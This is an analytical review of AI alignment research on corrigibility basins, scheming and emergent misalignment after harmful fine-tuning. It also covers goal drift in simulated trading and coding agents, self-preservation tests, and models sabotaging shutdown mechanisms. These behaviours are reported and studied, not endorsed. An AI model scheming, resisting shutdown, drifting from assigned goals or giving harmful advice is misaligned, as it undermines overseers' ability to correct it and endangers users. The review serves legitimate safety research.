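Repeated errors can carry an agent out of a basin of alignment even if each one is partly corrected. In an invented model, an agent starts with no error and designs a successor, which designs another, and so on. Each generation adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and alignment fails for good once the total is more than 5 in either direction. On average, alignment lasts about 30 generations if nothing corrects the errors, roughly 500 if each generation first removes 20% of the error it inherited, and more than 15,000 if it removes 40%.

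So a basin can protect an agent for a very long time, but not forever, and the protection grows much faster than the strength of the correction. These numbers apply only to small, independent errors. A single large mistake can take an agent out of the basin, which Christiano compares to jumping to a different part of the landscape. He also concedes that some small changes to a mind would push it out, so designers have to restrict the changes that are likely to occur.

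A space probe that accepts new software by radio shows one way an agent can stop being correctable. Its operators can send it almost any program, including one that changes the language it will accept next. If they send a program that breaks the receiver, the probe will not receive any later message. While they can still reach it, the operators can repair the faults they notice, but nobody has an instrument that measures how corrigible an agent is.

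A small exception could also make an agent resist correction. One sceptic of the corrigibility basin imagines an agent that resolves to help its overseer in everything, unless the overseer someday tries to hurt a particular friend. The exception seems harmless because the agent never expects to use it, but it means the agent no longer accepts every correction. An agent that wanted to be fully corrigible might remove the exception after noticing it, but an agent that approved of the exception would protect it.

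Learning may take an agent into situations where it no longer predicts its overseer well. Christiano accepts this and suggests adversarial training, in which people search for cases where the agent goes wrong and train it on them. Yudkowsky worries that an AI system that is corrigible while weaker than people might reconsider corrigibility once it becomes more intelligent, with unforeseen results. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the agent reasons, so it wouldn't be a separate rule for the agent to re-examine. Whether this is true of real systems depends on how they learn corrigibility.

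### Whether alignment needs a shared metabolism

Landry thinks the valley won't last. An agent has to take in energy and materials to act. To be aligned with people, it must do this in a way that also lets them feed and maintain themselves. He concludes that two kinds of agent will become aligned over time to the extent that they share a metabolism, and will otherwise diverge. He calls this the general theory of alignment convergence. Since silicon hardware and human bodies differ down to their molecules, he expects the interests of machines and people to diverge however well people design the machines.

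Cooperation between unlike organisms doesn't follow this pattern. A tree makes sugar from sunlight, which a fungus can't do. Most land plants nevertheless trade sugar for minerals with fungi in their roots, and such partnerships have existed for more than 400 million years. Two seedlings of the same species compete for the same light and water because they have the same metabolism.

Landry could answer that trees and fungi share what matters, since both consist of carbon compounds and need liquid water. But this is true of all known organisms, so if that similarity is what matters, biology can't provide a case without it. Organisms with conflicting requirements are a harder test. Oxygen kills many of the bacteria in the human gut, yet these bacteria live inside animals that need it to survive. They occupy a part of the body with very little oxygen, break down fibre that people can't digest,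 and release substances that the body uses as fuel.

Another case supports him. More than two billion years ago, microbes that released oxygen as waste changed the atmosphere without having to intend it. The oxygen probably poisoned many organisms that had evolved without it. Some bacteria still avoid oxygen, including bacteria in the gut, so even this change left some places where the older way of life could continue.

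These cases differ in whether each side gains from the other's survival. A shared metabolism doesn't guarantee that. An online summary of Landry's argument itself notes that chimpanzees share most of our biology and still lost to people in the competition for resources. The summary's more serious claim is that people would have nothing to offer self-sufficient machines as workers, thinkers or mates. If so, trade wouldn't protect people.

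Care doesn't depend on getting something in return, though, as when people keep old dogs that no longer guard anything. An agent that valued people for their own sake would have a reason to leave them enough air and water, even if it ran on sunlight and silicon. Landry expects selection to gradually eliminate such care, but that is the separate argument for substrate-needs convergence. Comparing metabolisms adds a reason to expect conflicts over resources and living conditions, but it doesn't show that machines would always settle them against people.

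### Many ways to be unaligned

Many different directions count as "unaligned." In 100 dimensions, one can choose more than 19 million directions that are all at least 60 degrees apart. At most one of them could be less than 30 degrees from what people want, and the others would be at least 60 degrees from it and from one another. In the Bit Universe, the agent that wants 1111 and the agent that wants 0000 have completely opposite goals, though people might have no use for either result.

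Unaligned agents are not natural allies. One that wants the Earth covered in data centres and one that wants it covered in paperclips would both harm people, and each would want to stop the other. Both might still need the same means, such as electricity. An aligned agent that runs a hospital needs electricity too, so securing a power supply doesn't show whether an agent's final goal is safe.

Scheming would be an extreme case of different goals sharing the same means. Carlsmith reports an objection from the researcher Katja Grace that once a model behaves well only to gain power later, the content of its final goal no longer affects its behaviour in training. Training would then do nothing to keep the goal in place, so the goal could "float around" among all those that would motivate the same behaviour. For example, it might change from making paperclips to proving theorems while the model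 kept passing the same tests in order to gain power later.

Models could converge on scheming even if their goals changed almost arbitrarily. But a model that schemes to protect its present goal has less reason to do so if scheming doesn't stop that goal from drifting. Scheming could still make sense if the model cared about AI systems gaining power whatever they wanted, or if it expected its later goals to be close enough to its present one. Each of these adds a condition to the claim that almost any long-term goal would give a model reason to scheme.

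Directions that look unrelated may also be connected inside a real network. In experiments on emergent misalignment, for example, training a language model to do one narrow harmful thing made it misbehave in many other ways, which we wouldn't expect if the dimensions were independent.

### A target or a region

How rare aligned directions are depends heavily on what people require. If a change in 100 dimensions has to point within 30 degrees of one direction, fewer than one direction in $10^{30}$ qualifies. If it only has to avoid making things worse along five of those dimensions, such as the supply of breathable air, one direction in 32 is safe. With 20 such conditions, about one in a million is safe. These conditions are invented, but they show that a long list of requirements, each easy to meet alone, can be as hard to satisfy as a precise target.

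Yudkowsky asks for a future worth having, which is a higher standard than survival. If a machine left people alone on Earth and filled the rest of the galaxy with something pointless, humanity would survive, but the outcome would not meet his standard. Anyone who calls alignment a tiny target or a broad basin should therefore specify which standard they mean.

Neither standard needs an exact end point. Dearnaley considers an agent that could become fully aligned in two slightly different ways. While it is far from both, the same changes bring it closer to each, so it can make progress without choosing between them. It has to choose only when the two directions diverge, and either choice is safe if both would suit people.

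An agent that keeps changing needs something to pull it back toward the safe range. In the model of successive generations, an agent without correction starts in the middle of that range and usually leaves it within a few dozen generations. The correction doesn't have to hold the agent at one point. It can work like a thermostat that keeps a house between 19 and 21 degrees.

The safe region will also move, because people change their minds. An agent aimed at a list of values from 1800 would now be enforcing many that most people reject. A corrigible agent could follow the change, but it could also satisfy its overseers by altering what they want. One commenter on *Corrigibility* proposes that the agent go by what people would have wanted if they had known about any manipulation and the agent hadn't intentionally changed them. That rule would have to stay fixed while almost everything else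 about the target moved.

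## What experiments on language models show about direction

Training that shifts a language model's answers in one direction on one subject can also change its answers on others. Researchers have measured such changes by training models on harmful examples, comparing the preferences of different models, and watching whether an agent keeps to a goal over a long task. Others have counted how often models try to avoid shutdown. Two models that change in the same direction can still end up different. If they end up alike, it may be because they learned from the same text rather than because they worked out that the same means would serve their goals.

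### A narrow lesson that spreads

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves and arguing for wiping out humanity. This is now called emergent misalignment. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent intent behind the examples seemed to matter more than the code.

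The size of the effect depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 preregistered questions.

Later researchers produced the effect with other kinds of data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to the eight unrelated questions 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice in the same fields.

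The original insecure code has produced less misalignment in other models. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on it and got misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time. The version that presented the code as teaching material gave 4.5% to 8.0%, whereas Betley and colleagues found less misalignment with that version than with the original. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on insecure code and measured an average misalignment rate of zero on the original eight questions, although other tests detected some change.

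Some of the smaller misalignment rates may not mean much. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) got rates from 3.7% to 12.9% for the same set of answers, depending on which language model judged them and how they treated borderline scores. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but peculiar data. Training on unpopular aesthetic tastes produced a rate of 5.9%, and training on scatological answers produced 4.5%. A rate of about 5% might therefore show only that unusual training data weakens a model's earlier safety training. That is a less convincing explanation for the 35% rate in the experiment by Vetter and colleagues.

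### Worse in different ways

Domingues and colleagues trained their eight models on each of thirteen datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and telling users what they want to hear, because a single rate wouldn't show what kind of misconduct a model had learned. They expressed each change as a fraction of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The average over all behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size.

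The lowest score may be due to the training method. The researchers used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. In Qwen3.8-27B, these additions reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers. Ministral's score is also uncertain, because the model lost almost seven percentage points on ordinary tests of ability, and a less able model can give worse answers without any change in its values.

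Nearly all the averages moved toward worse conduct, but the mix of behaviours varied. Of 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the original eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Gemma-4-31B changed by 0.425 on deception and by less than 0.07 on every other behaviour.

These models share a general direction but vary widely around it. The mixes look alike at the highest misalignment rates, but Domingues and colleagues point out that models that do badly on everything have little room left to differ, so the similarity may not indicate a common end point. The behaviour also doesn't seem to result from instrumental reasoning, since it is hard to think of a goal that a model would advance by telling a stranger to electrocute himself.

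### Whether separately trained models share an internal direction

While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can average these over misaligned answers, subtract the average over aligned ones and treat the difference as a direction. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues extracted such directions from models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the cosines between these directions were above 0.8, meaning the angles were less than 37 degrees. In the 5,120 dimensions of Qwen2.5-14B, two random directions would almost always be within three degrees of a right angle.

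Li and colleagues then rewrote some of the advice as computer code without changing its content, and included a training dataset of harmless odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The table shows how closely the resulting directions matched.

| Base model | Training data compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
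| Olmo-3.1-32B | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and odd tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and odd tastes as code | −0.12 |

The directions for two datasets are close when both look like chat, even if one is harmless, and far apart when one looks like code. Interventions gave a similar result. Olmo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction from its activations reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.3%. If there were one general direction for misalignment, removing it should have lowered the rate in both cases.

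The similarity between models fine-tuned on different advice datasets extends beyond average activations to the components that push the models toward misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads, the components that move information between words, by how far each one pushed the model in its misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. All the top-five heads were in six layers, which contain 96 heads. If each top five had been drawn at random from those 96, the expected number of heads common to all three would have been about 0.01.

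Restoring each model's top five heads to their original behaviour reduced misaligned answers from 39% to 23% for medical advice, from 51% to 13% for finance and from 42% to 11% for sports. Restoring random heads in the same layers had much less effect. The test used only nine prompts. All the training data was advice, so the result doesn't conflict with what Li and colleagues found for code.

Nadaf's results are harder to reconcile with theirs. Nadaf looked for a shared structure in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read identical answers after a description of the speaker as either reckless or careful, and the difference in activations was similar across four subjects, including code. Blocking this small set of directions during fine-tuning on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size made no difference. Adding the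 directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

One possible explanation is that a model represents a reckless programmer and a reckless doctor along much the same direction, but training on insecure code doesn't push it far that way. This would fit the low rates Nadaf got from insecure code. But the evidence comes from one model, and blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the intervention may have removed more than the cause of the spread.

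These comparisons all use versions of the same base model. They show that different training data can push that model in similar directions. Testing for an attractor would require models that began far apart.

### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could in principle learn to give such advice without changing in any other way. Soligo and colleagues argue in a later paper that this narrow change is harder to produce than the broad one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for narrower solutions by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong case in which a model fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. Their search covered only one narrow fine-tuning task, so better solutions may exist.

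The spread could come from mechanisms that a model uses for many subjects. Suppose a model has a single internal setting for how careful the speaker is. Training can make the model's medical advice reckless by changing that setting, which also affects its advice on money and sport. To affect only medical advice, training would have to create an exception for every other subject, and the medical examples provide no training signal for those exceptions.

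*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) offers some support for this idea. In an artificial dataset with six tasks in five subject areas, misalignment learned in one area spread more to the other areas on tasks the original model did well. Models may handle well-learned tasks with the same computations in every area and treat less familiar ones case by case. With only six tasks, the evidence is suggestive at best.

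Nadaf tested another explanation, that a model can drift toward a bad persona without increasing its loss, the quantity that training reduces. However, the loss curved upward along the directions toward that persona about seven times as sharply as along comparable random ones. Nadaf also found that the first training step on insecure code shifts a model toward misaligned answers to unrelated questions. But a step on ordinary friendly chat shifted it further that way, so an early shift doesn't show that a model will end up misaligned.

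The broad change also varies between questions. Li and colleagues used the original model's activations to measure how far each test question was from the training data. Across twelve combinations of model and data, the models gave less harmful answers to questions further from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. This pattern is easier to explain as generalisation from examples than as the adoption of a new final goal.

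### Villains in the training text

The shared directions may come from the text used to train the models before fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a feature (a recurring pattern in a model's activations) that could make the model misaligned when researchers strengthened it. The training documents that activated it most strongly were quotations from morally questionable characters.

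Vetter and colleagues found related features in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules, and weakened those for refusal and empathy. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, much more than fine-tuning did. These results are better evidence of a common direction across models, although the researchers matched the features by hand from descriptions of what activates them, so the matches depend partly on their judgement.

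Most of the effective features led to talk of power and control that described ethical limits as obstacles. The likely source of this talk is fiction, although it resembles instrumental convergence. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activated the features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. A model that has learned to write like a villain will talk about ruling the world because villains do, without working out that power would help it achieve anything.

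However, fine-tuning on web pages of villain stories didn't reliably make a model misaligned, whereas fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. So earlier training text may supply the direction, while the form of the later examples affects whether the model moves in that direction. The web pages were only a stand-in for the companies' own training data, which is secret.

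Li and colleagues reject the idea that a model simply becomes an evil character. When they told ordinary models to act evil, the harmfulness of the answers did not vary consistently with distance from the fine-tuning data. This counts against a complete change of character, though fine-tuning might still bring out a bad character mainly in settings similar to its data.

### Preferences that grow more alike

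Emergent misalignment starts with researchers pushing a model. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied the preferences that models already have. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The model had to reply with "A" or "B". From these choices they estimated an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each outcome. The estimated probability of choosing outcome 1 over outcome 2 is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below

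$$z = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}$$

The probability is therefore 50% when the two averages are equal. More capable models, as measured by a standard knowledge test, had more consistent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, like the preferences of Omohundro's traveller. The more capable models also had more similar utilities, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from overlapping text.

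This appears to be the best evidence here for a shared end point, and it fits the claim that intelligence moves goals in one direction. But a decrease in measurement error could produce some of the same pattern without any change in values. Suppose two models have identical preferences, but half of the variation in each one's measured utilities is random error. Their measurements would have a correlation of about 0.5. If error made up only a tenth of the variation, the correlation would be about 0.9. Larger models answer more consistently, so their measured preferences would look more alike even if smaller models had the same underlying preferences.

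Forced choices can also make a model appear indifferent between two outcomes when it may not have compared them. Mazeika and colleagues sensibly asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, but under this method a model that always replies "A" appears indifferent.

The content of the shared preferences also fits common training better than instrumental reasoning. Most of the models clustered together on US policy questions. We would expect such agreement from models trained on similar text and then trained further by companies in similar ways, but not from a shared need for electricity. As models became more capable, their preferences moved further away from gaining power by force. Their preference for other kinds of power was moderate and showed no trend with capability.

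One result does resemble an item on Bostrom's list. As the argument for goal preservation predicts, larger models were more opposed to futures in which their own preferences were reversed, especially strong ones. But the measure is a correlation between how strong a preference was and how much the model disliked losing it. Random error weakens correlations, so some of the trend could come from measurements of larger models containing less of it. A model that says it dislikes a change also may not act to prevent it.

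Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether stated preferences affect what models do. They repeated the elicitation with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of new choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund some outcome if the model won. Judges who didn't know the outcome at stake compared work done for an outcome the model had ranked high with work for one it had ranked low.

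The high-ranked prize led to better work 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. The models were capable of better work, since a direct appeal to try hard produced the better piece 77% of the time. They did worse when the prize was something harmful that their training had probably taught them to avoid.

The test measures only how well models write for an imaginary prize, and a model might already be doing its best without one. Mazeika and colleagues did find that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when answering open-ended questions. But instrumental convergence requires goals that an agent plans for, and a consistent ranking of outcomes isn't enough to show that a model has such goals.

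### Drift toward whatever came before

An agent can also change what it pursues during a task without any change to its weights, because the text of what it has read and done affects its next step. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with a simulated investment fund. They told each of four models either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies in the fund, and the two goals required buying different stocks. Over 30 trading quarters, the model received emails and news stories that favoured the other goal, though none told it to switch.

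The researchers measured drift by how much less of its budget the model put into the right stocks under pressure than without it. With a plain statement of the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A firmer instruction to pursue only the assigned goal reduced drift in every case. The agents left the profit goal more readily than the emissions goal, though one might expect the reverse if they drifted toward generally useful means such as money. However, the messages about emissions may just have been more persuasive, and the profits would have gone to the fund, not the model.

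*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports a clearer bias. Three models worked as programmers under rules that sometimes conflicted with values such as security and privacy. They readily broke rules that went against those values, especially as arguments for breaking them accumulated, but mostly resisted pressure to abandon the values. The exception was Grok Code Fast 1, which drifted away from privacy. The models generally drifted toward values that companies probably train into them. The study covered only values related to safety, so drift on other matters may not have this bias.

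Arike and colleagues also tested whether a means can become an end, as curiosity may have done in animals. They had agents pursue a temporary goal as a step toward their main one and then return to the main goal. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the agents kept pursuing the temporary goal afterward. The researchers found evidence that this came from pattern-matching, in which a model continues the patterns in its recent text.

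Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiments with newer models. Under the original pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the profit goal with almost no drift. The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 quarters before another model took over. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to the assigned goal in every setting tested.

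In their version of the temporary-goal test, the temporary goal was to cut emissions, which isn't on Bostrom's list. Several models recognised when to return to profit and invested new money accordingly, but kept the low-emission stocks they already held. This looks more like an unfinished task than a new final goal. Another test changed the assigned goal from profit to low emissions after fifteen quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet that reasons before it acts mostly switched, so the other two may simply have been continuing as before, which could be mistaken for goal preservation.

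The goal a drifting agent ends up with therefore depends on its recent history. The same model can settle on profit after one history and on low emissions after another, so these experiments provide no evidence that agents drift toward the same goal regardless of their history.

### Instrumental behaviour on request

A more direct test is to put models in situations where self-preservation or gaining power would be useful. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) does this with InstrumentalEval, a set of tests for behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or self-replication. Qwen3-30B Instruct showed such behaviour in 82% of cases when a short addition to the prompt encouraged it, and in 3% when the addition discouraged it. Larger models showed less of it than smaller ones under the discouraging prompt.

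The gap of 79 percentage points shows that instructions strongly affect this behaviour. It is weak evidence about whether the model would arrive at the behaviour by reasoning, because a model that avoids shutdown when encouraged to may only be obeying. The low rate under the prompt against avoiding shutdown is compatible with instrumental convergence. That prompt changes what the agent is trying to do, and Omohundro expected his drives only where nobody had explicitly counteracted them.

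Experiments on shutdown have a similar problem. Gupta and colleagues discuss one in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite an instruction to allow shutdown. Later investigators traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and to the incentive to finish the task. The ambiguity is a good reason to doubt that the models valued their own survival, but the incentive to finish a task is also what makes Omohundro's chess robot resist being switched off. If a model sabotages the mechanism because it can't finish otherwise, its behaviour is instrumental and doesn't require a separate drive to survive.

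Mazeika and colleagues came closer to distinguishing a preference for useful means from a preference for familiar ones. They built 20 small scenarios in which one starting situation was more likely than another to lead to a good outcome. Larger models' preferences between the starting situations more closely matched the chances of reaching the good outcome, and the match disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic chances. This suggests that the models value some things as means. But the models could instead have learned from human writing which situations people consider promising, without calculating anything.

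A test based on the battery example could help distinguish a model that reasons about means from one that has merely learned that machines in stories hoard energy. Researchers could give one model many unrelated final goals, such as making paperclips, proving theorems and growing seedlings, never recommend or forbid securing power, and vary whether batteries would help. A model that reasons about means should install the batteries for every goal when the grid fails and for none when it doesn't, while one that has only learned the pattern from stories would install them either way.
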